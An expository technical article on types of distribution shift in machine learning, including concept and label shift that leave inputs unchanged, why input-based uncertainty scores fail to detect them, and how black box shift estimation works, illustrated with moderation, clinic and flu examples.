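# Distribution shifts that leave the inputs unchanged, and why input-based uncertainty misses them

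## How data can change after a model is trained

A supervised model learns from worked examples to predict a target from an input. In content moderation, for example, the input is a post, the target is the risk level that the platform's rules assign to it, and the examples are old posts that human moderators have already labeled. The model stays the same after training, but the data can change. Users may post new slang or a new video format, which changes the inputs. If the platform rewrites its rules, the correct risk levels can change even though the same kinds of posts keep arriving.

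In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) quantify a rewrite of this sort. Working with Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social platform RedNote, they collected 50,000 public posts on the theme of hostility between men and women. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels, from safe to high-risk. A policy revision built around exemptions then changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts, although their text and images stayed the same. If a model had labeled every post correctly under the old policy and was not updated, its error rate would rise from 0 to 20 percent.

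Real models started lower and also fell. One was a language model that looks up similar old posts, with their labels, before it answers. The researchers kept the old labels in place for this model. Averaged over the four levels, its precision (of the posts it puts in a level, the share that belong there) fell from 65 to 54 percent, and its recall (of the posts that belong in a level, the share it finds) fell by the same amount. A model fine-tuned on the posts dropped from 77.2 to 65.1 percent in precision and from 76.6 to 65.6 percent in recall. The researchers' own system still scored about 83 percent on both measures because the researchers, who knew the new answers, had relabeled its stored posts.

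This benchmark is simpler than a live platform, where users also read the new rules. Some of them would start to write differently, so the posts would probably change along with the labels. Still, policy changes that alter labels are common enough that companies plan for them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine et al., 2026) describes how specialists at the company relabel an existing reference set when a policy changes. Every item then has both an old and a new label, so the team can count how many labels changed before it uses any model.

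### The joint distribution

Write x for the input and y for the target. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. A trained model is a fixed rule that turns x into a guess at y, so if its long-run error rate rises in use, the joint distribution must have changed. What remains is to find out which part of it did. Any joint distribution splits in two equivalent ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) takes as the starting point for sorting shifts into types:

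p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The input distribution p(x) describes how often each input occurs, whatever its target, and p(y|x) is the probability of each target given the input. The frequency of each class is p(y), and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 posts are sarcastic and 60 are plain, and that 75 percent of the sarcastic posts and 10 percent of the plain ones break the rules. The probability that a post is both sarcastic and in violation is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Starting instead from the posts that break the rules gives the same result, since 36 posts in 100 do so and 30 of those 36 are sarcastic, and 0.36 × 0.83 is about 0.30. A model trained on these posts learns to flag the sarcastic posts and pass the plain ones. In every 100 posts, it is wrong about 10 sarcastic posts and 6 plain ones, an error rate of 16 percent. The table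 shows how this model performs after two changes.

| | Sarcastic posts per 100 | Violations among sarcastic posts | Violations among plain posts | Model's errors per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 40 | 75% | 10% | 16 |
| Sarcasm becomes more common | 70 | 75% | 10% | 20.5 |
| Moderators exempt most sarcasm | 40 | 25% | 10% | 36 |

### Covariate shift and concept shift

When sarcasm becomes more common, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. This is called covariate shift, because statisticians call inputs covariates. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast,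 but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

When moderators exempt sarcasm, p(y|x) changes, which is called concept shift. The same thing happened in medicine in 2017, when two American heart associations lowered the blood pressure that counts as hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 (Al Kibria, 2019, *Racial/ethnic disparities in prevalence, treatment, and control of hypertension among US adults*). The American College of Cardiology's *Impact of 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline* (2018) reports that in a survey of 9,623 people, weighted to represent US adults, 31.9 percent had hypertension under the old definition and 45.6 percent under the new one, based on the same readings. The survey involved no model, but one that had learned the old definition perfectly would now miss hypertension in 13.7 percent of adults.

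Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Hodge and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases in which p(x) stays the same. It is more convenient to use the term for any change in p(y|x), and to call the shift pure when p(x) stays the same. Authors also disagree about how to classify particular cases. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine, which would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. The paper calls this "data shift", but if the model's inputs don't include vaccination status, the same patient data now correspond to a lower chance of death, which is a change in p(y|x).

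The split p(y) · p(x|y) gives two more types of shift, label shift and class-conditional shift. *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023) lists all four types. In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but p(x|y) stays the same. For example, more patients have flu during flu season, but the symptoms of flu are the same. Other papers call this prior probability shift, target shift or global drift. In class-conditional shift, p(x|y) changes but p(y) stays the same, for example when spammers reword their messages but send as many as before. Many papers shorten this name to "conditional shift".

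Both splits describe the same distribution, so a change that looks simple in one can look messy in the other. Exempting sarcasm changed only one number in the table, but it changed both p(y) and p(x|y). The share of violating posts fell from 36 to 16 percent. The share of sarcasm fell from 83 to 63 percent among violating posts and rose from 16 to 36 percent among permitted ones. The exemption moved 20 of every 100 posts, all of them sarcastic, from the violating class to the permitted one, so p(x) stayed the same. Most combinations of changes in p(y) and p(x|y) would have changed p(x).

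Researchers have not even settled on how to measure these shifts. One difficulty is that p(y|x) is undefined at an input that never occurs, so there may be nothing to compare if the old and new inputs barely overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes pairing each old input with new ones by optimal transport, which turns the old input distribution into the new one with the least total movement, and then comparing the targets within the pairs.

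Research on data streams, where examples arrive one after another and the distribution may change at any time, makes the same distinction under older names. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, give the usual terms, which are real drift for a change in p(y|x) and virtual drift for a change in p(x). "Virtual" is misleading, since a change in inputs from day to night can make a vision model fail. "Concept drift" is more confusing, because some authors use it only for real drift and others, including Hinder and colleagues, use it for any change in the data. They also restate the distinction in terms of time. Under virtual drift the inputs depend on when they arrive, and under real drift the target still depends on the time after the input is known. (Their text mistakenly has "independence" in the description of real drift.) Checking for virtual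 drift requires only the inputs and their dates, while checking for real drift also requires the targets.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The hope that a model's uncertainty will reveal its failures rests on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the target that remains when the input is known. If 75 percent of sarcastic posts break the rules, and the model can only tell whether a post is sarcastic, then the best possible guess about a sarcastic post is wrong a quarter of the time, however many posts anyone collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. An estimate of that 75 percent is typically off by about 22 percentage points when it is based on four sarcastic posts, and by less than half a point when it is based on 10,000.

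Epistemic uncertainty should therefore be high in unfamiliar conditions, where training examples were scarce. A night-time street is unlike anything in a daytime training set, so the data are consistent with many answers there. If a program can measure this uncertainty, it can slow the car down. Hodge and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement for safety-critical machines, in which a detector, ideally one that produces an uncertainty score, triggers human intervention or a safe fallback.

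Uncertainty scores are also attractive because they are available as soon as the input arrives, whereas the outcome the model was predicting may take months to arrive or never come. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. None was retrained or adjusted during the study, and the performance measured before launch did not last in any of them. Monitoring by outcomes lagged because outcomes were recorded late. Missing inputs and delays in the data gave earlier signs of trouble.

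That evidence supports monitoring the inputs, but it comes from cases in which the inputs themselves were altered. The exemption for sarcasm doesn't change the inputs. Sarcastic posts are as common in the training data as before, and the epistemic uncertainty about them is still under half a point, even though the model is now wrong about three in every four.

### One input or a whole batch

People check inputs in two ways, which fail differently. The first is an input-based score, a number computed for one input from that input and the trained model, without the true target. Epistemic uncertainty counts as such a score, however a method estimates it. The second is an input monitor, which tests a batch of unlabelled inputs, or the model's outputs for them, and raises an alarm when the batch looks unlike the training data.

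In the earlier example, sarcastic posts rise from 40 in 100 to 70 in one month. Each post is still familiar, so a score computed for a single post should not be high. A test on the whole batch can detect the change. If the true rate were still 40 percent, the count in a random sample of 100 posts would typically differ from 40 by about 5, and 70 is six times that far away. If there is instead a single bizarre post among 10,000 normal ones, a score for each post can pick it out, but a batch test will average it away.

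Batch tests that compare only inputs can raise alarms over harmless changes, a weakness that motivates *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026). Suppose sarcasm had fallen to 10 posts in 100. The count would be just as far from 40 and the test would raise just as strong an alarm, yet the model's error rate would have dropped to 11.5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues study models that read a labelled table and predict new rows without retraining. Their monitor briefly trains the last part of such a model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying right on a small labelled set, and it treats unusual success on the labelled set as the sign of a harmful shift. They prove a limit on false alarms. With a nominal rate of 5 percent and 99 calibration runs, a batch whose inputs follow the training distribution sets off the monitor at most 6 percent of the time.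 This limit applies to p(x), not to the labels.

Total variation distance, a common measure in this literature, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance between the input distributions with 40 and 70 percent sarcasm is 0.3. After the exemption, the distance is 0 for the inputs but 0.2 for the joint distribution of inputs and labels, because the probability of "sarcastic and in violation" has fallen from 0.30 to 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that the monitor's signal responds to a shift holds only when the distance between the input distributions is close to 1. They checked the proof's condition on ten benchmarks and it held on none, so the evidence for the monitor at moderate shifts is experimental.

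AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen shifted case above a randomly chosen unshifted one, so guessing gives 0.5. If three shifted cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unshifted cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the shifted case scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.83.

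## Which changes leave the inputs unchanged

The joint distribution is p(x) times p(y|x), so if it changes while p(x) stays the same, p(y|x) must have changed. Every shift that leaves the inputs unchanged is therefore a pure concept shift, even if another name also fits it. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news articles into local and world news, which depends on where the newspaper is. Two newspapers in different countries could receive the same articles and sort them differently, so a model trained on one's labels would make mistakes at the other.

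A change in p(y|x) may or may not change how common each class is. The frequency of a class is the average of p(y|x) over all inputs, where Σ stands for a sum:

p(y) = Σₓ p(x) · p(y|x)

The exemption for sarcasm cut the share of violating posts from 36 to 16 percent. Suppose instead that the moderators exempt slightly less sarcasm and also ban a common kind of plain post. Violations fall from 75 to 30 percent of sarcastic posts and rise from 10 to 40 percent of plain ones. In every 100 posts, 12 sarcastic and 24 plain ones now break the rules, for the same total of 36 as under the original rules. The old model still flags all 40 sarcastic posts, 28 of them wrongly, and misses the 24 plain violations. It is therefore wrong about 52 posts in 100, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though the inputs and the number of violations are unchanged.

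### Swapped labels

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, a hypothetical in which people suddenly start calling all cats "dogs" and all dogs "cats". The pictures stay the same, but a model that had told cats from dogs with 95 percent accuracy would now be right only 5 percent of the time.

If half of the pictures show cats, half are still labelled "cat" after the swap, so p(y) is unchanged, as is p(x). But p(x|y) changes, because the pictures labelled "cat" now show dogs. By the definitions given earlier, this is both a class-conditional shift and a pure concept shift. If 70 percent of the pictures showed cats, the share of "cat" labels would drop to 30 percent, so the swap would change both p(y) and p(x|y), still without changing the pictures.

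Most class-conditional shifts change the input distribution. That distribution is a mixture of the class distributions, so it stays the same only if the other classes gain whatever one class loses. When spammers reword their messages, the mixture changes because the old wording doesn't start appearing in legitimate mail. In the swap, each class gets the other's pictures, so the gains and losses cancel.

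The changes cancel out when people relabel equal numbers of existing cases in each direction, as the moderators did when they exempted 18 sarcastic posts in every 100 and banned 18 plain ones, so a full swap isn't necessary. Zhang and colleagues consider such extreme changes rare in practice and expect most tasks to drift slowly.

### Conflicting names

The names of these shifts are confusing because authors disagree about which ones leave the inputs unchanged. Most research on label shift uses the definition given earlier, with p(x|y) held fixed, including Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Some of this research goes under the name "quantification", as Chow (2022) notes in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*.

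Other texts define label shift with the inputs held fixed. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes, "The feature distribution X is the same, but the label distribution Y changes." Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, write that in label shift "the input features are assumed to be constant". Under this definition, label shift is a pure concept shift that also changes p(y), and no input monitor could detect it. Under the standard definition, p(x) usually changes too, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) even treats that change as a consequence of the change in p(y). An input monitor could therefore plausibly detect label shift under the standard definition.

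Valdenegro-Toro's own example fits the standard definition better. A cough was a warning sign during the COVID-19 pandemic and is a minor matter now, so the same symptom now means something different. But a pandemic also makes coughs more common, which changes the inputs.

Diet and colleagues' definitions have another gap, because they reserve "concept shift" for changes in both the inputs and the relation between inputs and targets. Swapping the labels of equally common cats and dogs changes neither p(x) nor p(y), so under these definitions it is not a covariate, label or concept shift.

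*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives a third definition of label shift, in which p(y) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Since p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs, it can then change only if p(x) does, so this is a covariate shift. Such a shift happened when sarcastic posts rose from 40 to 70 in 100, which raised the share of violating posts from 36 to 55.5 percent.

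"Conditional shift" can mean a change in P(X|Y) or a change in P(Y|X). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the first meaning, "conditional shift (P(X|Y) changes)", and lists concept shift separately. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for a change in P(X|Y), with P(Y) held fixed. Li, Song and colleagues train a model for tables on artificial data and create conditional shifts by sampling some rows of each class more often than others, depending on the features. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the air, uses the term for a change in P(Y|X), "often also called concept shift".

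The confusion affects practical advice. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* lists conditional shift among the problems that reweighting or aligning the data can often partly solve, but says these methods break down under concept shift. The cat and dog swap is both kinds of shift, so whether these methods can help depends on what else someone knows about the change.

### When label shift leaves the inputs unchanged

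From here on, label shift has its standard meaning. Write q for the distributions after the shift. Since p(x|y) stays the same, the old and new input distributions mix the same ingredients in different proportions:

p(x) = Σᵧ p(y) · p(x|y)

q(x) = Σᵧ q(y) · p(x|y)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the condition under which the inputs stay the same. For every input x,

Σᵧ (q(y) − p(y)) · p(x|y) = 0

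If the class frequencies have changed, some of the differences q(y) − p(y) are not zero. The equation can then hold only if the class distributions are linearly dependent, which means that one class, or a mixture of several, has exactly the same input distribution as another class or a mixture of others.

With two classes, whatever one gains in frequency the other loses, and the condition becomes

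(q(1) − p(1)) · (p(x|1) − p(x|0)) = 0

In a two-class problem, label shift changes p(x) by the change in one class's frequency multiplied by the difference between the two classes' input distributions. If the frequencies have changed, p(x) can stay the same only if the two distributions are identical. In that case the inputs contain no information about the class, and a model can do no better than always predict the more common one. Label shift therefore changes p(x) in any two-class problem where the inputs contain some information about the class.

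Three classes are enough for a label shift to leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose every patient at a clinic has one of three diseases and reports one symptom. Disease 1 always causes a cough, disease 2 always causes a rash, and disease 3 causes one or the other equally often. Disease 3 therefore produces the same distribution of symptoms as an equal mix of diseases 1 and 2.

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 | Patients with a cough | Accuracy of always predicting disease 3 |
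|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Later | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 20% |

In the training data, 50 of every 100 patients have a cough. Of these, 20 have disease 1 and 30 have disease 3, so disease 3 is the best guess for a cough. It is also the best guess for a rash, so a well-trained model predicts disease 3 for everyone. Later, 50 of every 100 patients still have a cough, but now 40 of them have disease 1 and 10 have disease 3. The model's accuracy has fallen from 60 to 20 percent. A model trained on the new patients would predict disease 1 for a cough and disease 2 for a rash, and would be right 80 percent of the time.

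This is a label shift, because only the disease frequencies have changed and each disease still causes its symptoms exactly as before. It is also a pure concept shift, because the probability of disease 1 given a cough has doubled from 40 to 80 percent while the symptoms are as common as before. Half of the patients cough under any frequencies that make diseases 1 and 2 equally common, so the accuracy of always predicting disease 3 could be anything from 0 to 100 percent with the same distribution of symptoms.

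*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that only one set of class frequencies fits the new inputs if the class distributions are linearly independent, but that several can fit if they are dependent.

A program that estimates the frequencies may give no sign of this problem. One common method, expectation-maximization, starts from a guess at the class frequencies. It uses the guess to calculate how likely each new patient is to have each disease, adds up these probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats. At the clinic, if it starts from the old frequencies, it stays there and its output shows no change, but it also stays at a third for each disease if it starts there. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which the target is a real number and the inputs fall into a limited number of categories. The algorithm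 fits the new inputs exactly, but the answer depends on the starting guess.

Exact dependence is unavoidable when there are more classes than possible inputs, as with three diseases and two symptoms. With photographs or long medical records, it would be a coincidence. Near dependence is more realistic and almost as bad. Suppose that disease 3 causes a cough 51 percent of the time instead of 50. The shift then changes the share of patients who cough from 50.6 to 50.2 percent. It takes about 16,000 patients for the typical sampling error in this share to become as small as that change. The model's accuracy still falls from 60 to 20 percent.

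### A label shift that changes the inputs

With two classes, the change is usually easy to see. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have flu, and 90 percent of patients with flu and 20 percent of the others have a cough. In every 100 patients, 45 with flu and 10 without it cough, so 82 percent of the 55 who cough have flu. A model trained on these patients diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs, with a score of 0.82.

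When the flu season ends, only 10 patients in 100 have flu. Flu still causes the same symptoms, so 9 of those 10 patients cough, as do 18 of the 90 without flu. The share of patients who cough has dropped from 55 to 27 percent, and only a third of those who cough have flu. The model still gives each of them a score of 0.82, because the score depends only on the input, which is still a cough.

An input-based score therefore misses this shift, while an input monitor would detect it. The number of patients who cough in a random sample of 100 typically varies by about 5, but here it has dropped by 28. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that their monitor detected label shift in tabular data wherever the shift changed the inputs substantially.

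Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, turn this into an alarm that checks patients one at a time. Their application is dengue, a disease spread by mosquitoes, where a sudden outbreak makes an existing diagnostic model out of date. They show that under label shift with two classes, the ratio q(x)/p(x) depends on the input only through the old probability p(1|x):

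q(x)/p(x) = [q(1)/p(1) − q(0)/p(0)] · p(1|x) + q(0)/p(0)

The ratio measures how much more common an input is after the shift than before. In the flu example, it is 0.49 for a patient who coughs and 1.62 for one who doesn't. The formula also confirms that the ratio can equal 1 everywhere only if p(1|x) is the same for every input, which would make the inputs useless for diagnosis.

One version of the alarm keeps a running total. For each new patient, it raises the total to 1 if it has fallen below 1, then multiplies it by the patient's ratio. While flu is common, coughs keep lowering the total. Once flu becomes rare, most patients don't cough and the total grows, typically reaching 100 after roughly 30 patients. The calculation requires the new frequency of the disease. When this is unknown, Evans and G'Sell average over the possible values, and they show on real dengue data that this version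 can work.

Such an alarm doesn't show whether the model has become worse. Suppose flu is as common as ever, but a cough specialist opens next door and many patients with a cough go there instead. This would be a covariate shift, because the patients who still come with a cough are as likely to have flu as before. This shift could produce the same 27 percent.

| | At training | Later, if it is label shift | Later, if it is covariate shift |
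|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a cough | 55% | 27% | 27% |
| Patients with flu | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Flu among patients with a cough | 82% | 33% | 82% |
| Errors of the rule "a cough means flu" | 15% | 19% | 13% |
| Errors of the rule "nobody has flu" | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Under label shift, the model's error rate rises from 15 to 19 percent, and under covariate shift it falls to 13 percent. The right response also differs. If the clinic stopped diagnosing flu from a cough, the error rate would fall to 10 percent under label shift but rise to 30 percent under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues point out more generally that several assumptions can fit the same observations and call for different actions.

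Knowing what causes what can help in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues, building on earlier work by Schölkopf and others, argue that label shift suits problems where the target causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the target. This is only a guide, since the specialist next door changed who came to the clinic without changing how flu causes coughs.

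The choice doesn't matter when the input fully determines the target because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, both assumptions can then hold at once. If every patient who coughed had flu and nobody else did, a drop in coughs would mean an equal drop in flu under either assumption, and the old rule would stay correct.

### Estimating the new class frequencies

If label shift is the right assumption, the clinic can work out how common flu has become without testing anyone. Lipton and colleagues give an example of when this would be useful. A model trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays flags 0.1 percent of patients for months, in line with the true rate at training. In January it suddenly flags 5 percent. The model hasn't changed, so the X-rays must have, but the true rate of pneumonia need not be 5 percent, because the model raises some false alarms and misses some real cases.

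Black box shift estimation corrects for both kinds of mistake in four steps. It needs only the model's predictions, and the model can be biased or inaccurate.

1. Run the model on old examples with known labels that it didn't see in training. For each true class, record how often the model predicts each class. These shares form the confusion matrix C. In the flu example, the model diagnoses flu in 90 percent of the patients who have it and in 20 percent of those who don't.
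2. Run the model on the new, unlabelled inputs and record how often it predicts each class. The model now diagnoses flu in 27 percent of patients.
3. Write each of these new shares as a sum over the true classes. With q for the unknown frequency of flu, 0.27 = 0.9 · q + 0.2 · (1 − q).
4. Solve for the unknown frequencies. Here 0.07 = 0.7 · q, so q = 0.1.

The answer is 10 percent, which is correct. Counting the model's diagnoses would have given 27 percent. With more than two classes, step 3 gives one equation per class, or μ = C · q(y) in matrix form, where μ lists the share of each prediction. Multiplying μ by the inverse of C gives the new frequencies, q(y).

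Label shift justifies using the old shares of 90 and 20 percent for the new patients in step 3. A fixed model's prediction depends on the disease only through the symptoms, so if each disease causes the same symptoms as before, the model makes the same mistakes on each disease as before. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists knew a form of this estimator by 1966.

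The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* fills C with shares of all predictions, but the equation for the frequencies requires shares within each true class, as in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025). With shares of all predictions, the flu example becomes 0.27 = 0.45 · w(1) + 0.10 · w(0) and 0.73 = 0.05 · w(1) + 0.40 · w(0). The solution, w(1) = 0.2 and w(0) = 1.8, gives the ratios q(y)/p(y) rather than the frequencies. Multiplying each ratio by the old frequency of 0.5 gives the correct 10 and 90 percent.

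The ratios can be used to correct the model's scores. For a patient with a cough, the old probabilities were 0.82 for flu and 0.18 for no flu. Multiplying them by 0.2 and 1.8 gives about 0.16 and 0.33. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a one-third chance of flu, as in the table. Lipton and colleagues use the ratios as weights on the old examples and retrain the model.

The same reasoning gives a simple test for label shift. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's predictions has changed. Comparing predictions is much easier than comparing whole images. On images of handwritten digits, their test did nearly as well as an ideal test that used the true labels.

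A yes-or-no prediction discards information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "flu". A maximum likelihood method uses the full scores to find the class frequencies that make the new scores most probable. In experiments on artificial data and standard sets of small images, Garg and colleagues found that its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

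The maximum likelihood method needs calibrated scores, meaning that among patients with a score of 0.8, about 80 percent have flu. Suppose the flu model is overconfident and gives scores of 0.95 for a cough and 0.05 for no cough, when the true probabilities were 0.82 and 0.11. The maximum likelihood estimate is then 24 percent flu instead of 10 percent. The confusion matrix method still gives 10 percent, because overconfidence doesn't change the model's diagnoses here.

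### When the estimate fails

The confusion matrix may have no inverse. For example, a model that always predicts disease 3 does so before and after the shift, so its predictions provide no information about the disease frequencies. At the clinic with three diseases, a better model wouldn't help, because different disease frequencies can produce the same distribution of symptoms.

In other cases the inputs are informative enough and the problem is the model. Suppose only 5 percent of patients in the training data had flu, with the same symptoms as before. Then only 19 percent of patients who cough have flu, so the most accurate model never diagnoses it, and its confusion matrix has no inverse. Its scores still differ between patients who cough (0.19) and those who don't (under 0.01). Lipton and colleagues suggest using the scores instead of the diagnoses in such cases.

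When the matrix is close to having no inverse, the estimated frequencies are noisy. With two classes, the error in the estimated frequency is the error in the share of positive predictions, divided by the gap between the model's hit rate and its false alarm rate. In the flu example the gap is 0.7, and an estimate from 1,000 new patients is typically off by 2 percentage points. If the model instead diagnosed flu in 55 percent of the patients who have it and 50 percent of those who don't, the gap would be 0.05 and the typical error would be 32 points, even if both rates were known exactly.

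The method also assumes that every class in the new data was present in the training data. If a new disease that causes coughs appears, the equations have no term for it, so the calculation will assign its patients to flu or no flu. The method therefore excludes one situation that some authors count as label shift. Hodge and colleagues, for example, illustrate the term with a class that appears only after training.

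The most serious failure occurs when p(x|y) has changed. Suppose that flu still affects half of the patients, but a new strain causes a cough in only 34 percent of them. Of every 100 patients, 17 with flu and 10 without it now have a cough, so the overall share is again 27 percent. The calculation gives a flu rate of 10 percent, but the true rate is 50 percent, and the model's error rate is 43 percent instead of the expected 19. This case can't be distinguished from the other two using the unlabelled data.

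Lang and Liu (2025) note in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* that COVID-19 altered the distribution of symptoms even among patients with a known disease. To allow for such changes, they assume only that p(x|y) changes by the same factor h(x) in every class. They prove that the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data determine both h(x) and the new class frequencies if the old class distributions are linearly independent and a few technical conditions hold.

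Their assumption doesn't cover the new strain, which made coughs rarer among patients with flu but not among other patients. It also can't cover a shift that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. In that case, "nothing has changed" fits the data. Their assumptions allow only one answer to fit, so their method should conclude that nothing has changed.

Black box shift estimation also wrongly indicates that the exemption for sarcasm changed nothing. Before the exemption, the model flagged 40 percent of posts, including 83 percent of the violating posts and 16 percent of the permitted ones. It still flags 40 percent afterwards, so solving the equation still gives a violation rate of 36 percent, although the true rate is now 16 percent. Collecting more unlabelled posts would only make the wrong estimate more precise, because unlabelled inputs alone can't determine which labels go with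 them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves this in a more general setting.

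## What input-based uncertainty methods measure

Suppose that a platform's moderators have judged 1,000 posts that look identical to a model, and that 950 of them broke the rules. The model starts from a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every violation rate from 0 to 100 percent. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the 1,000 judgments into a posterior, a new distribution over rates with this mean and standard deviation:

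mean = (950 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.949

standard deviation = √(0.949 · 0.051 / 1,003) ≈ 0.007

The model therefore estimates the rate at about 95 percent, give or take 0.7 percentage points. Those 0.7 points are epistemic uncertainty, since more posts would reduce them.

Now the platform changes its rules so that only 5 percent of such posts break them. The posts look the same and arrive as often as before. For the next such post, the model still estimates about a 95 percent chance of a violation, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, because the formulas use only the old counts. The estimate is off by 90 percentage points, or about 130 standard deviations.

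The 0.7 points measure how precisely the old posts determine the old rate, not whether that rate still applies. With 100,000 old posts in the same proportion, the standard deviation would be 0.07 points, but the estimate would be just as wrong. A model trained from scratch on 1,000 posts under the new rules, 50 of them violations, would have the same standard deviation as the old model but make the opposite predictions.

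### Bayesian posteriors

A neural network may have millions of weights instead of a single rate, but the reasoning is the same. Write D for the training data and θ for the weights. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior p(θ|D) over the weights, and its prediction p(y|x, D) is the average of the predictions p(y|x, θ) over that posterior. The usual measure of its epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and the weights:

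I(y; θ | x, D) = H[p(y|x, D)] − E[H[p(y|x, θ)]]

Here E is the average over the posterior, and H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a label is. For a label with two values, entropy ranges from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (a fair coin). The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the aleatoric part. For the 1,000 posts, θ is the violation rate, and the formula gives 0.2902 − 0.2895 = 0.0007 bits.

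*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains what the mutual information measures when the loss on each post is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It is the model's expected excess loss over a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The expectation is an average over the posterior, so it assumes that the new label comes from the same process as the old ones.

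| | Estimated rate | True rate | Mutual information | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar post, old rules | 95% | 95% | 0.0007 bits | almost 0 |
| Post unlike any in the training data | 50% | unknown | 0.28 bits | 0 to 1 bit |
| Familiar post, new rules | 95% | 5% | 0.0007 bits | 3.8 bits |

The second row covers the case where the training data contain no information about the new kind of post, so only the uniform prior remains. The excess loss then depends on the true rate and averages 0.28 bits over all possible rates. In the third row, the actual excess loss is more than 5,000 times the mutual information.

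The exact posterior of a large network is too hard to compute, so practical methods sample from an approximation. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, implements many of these methods. One draws 100 sets of weights from a bell-shaped approximation to the posterior. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network 100 times on the same input, switching off a random half of its activations each time, and treats the results as posterior samples. Both methods leave the formula for mutual information unchanged.

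### Ensembles, distances and error predictors

A deep ensemble is several copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting points. The average in the formula now runs over the copies, so the epistemic part measures how much they disagree. If two copies both give a probability of 0.95, the epistemic part is zero. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each copy's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic. After the rules change, copies that learned from the same 1,000 posts all still give about 0.95, so the epistemic part stays near zero.

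Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually in feature space, where each input is represented by the numbers the network computes just before its prediction. Deep deterministic uncertainty, one of the methods in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training features of each class and gives a high score to an input with low density under every class's distribution. A related method measures the distance to the centre of each class. A new post that looks like the earlier 1,000 maps to the same point in feature space, so it gets the same score under either set of rules.

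The last family learns from the model's mistakes. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, applies one such method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, to a model that ranks stocks. A second model g(x) learns to predict the first model's error on examples that the first model didn't see in training. Subtracting an estimate a(x) of the unavoidable error leaves the epistemic part:

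e(x) = g(x) − a(x)

A model that flags all 1,000 posts is wrong 5 percent of the time, and no other model would do better. So g(x) and a(x) are both 0.05, and e(x) is zero. Under the new rules the model is wrong 95 percent of the time, but g(x) is still 0.05, because the real outcomes this family learns from all date from before the change.

All four families therefore produce a score of the same form:

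s(x) = F(x; D, r)

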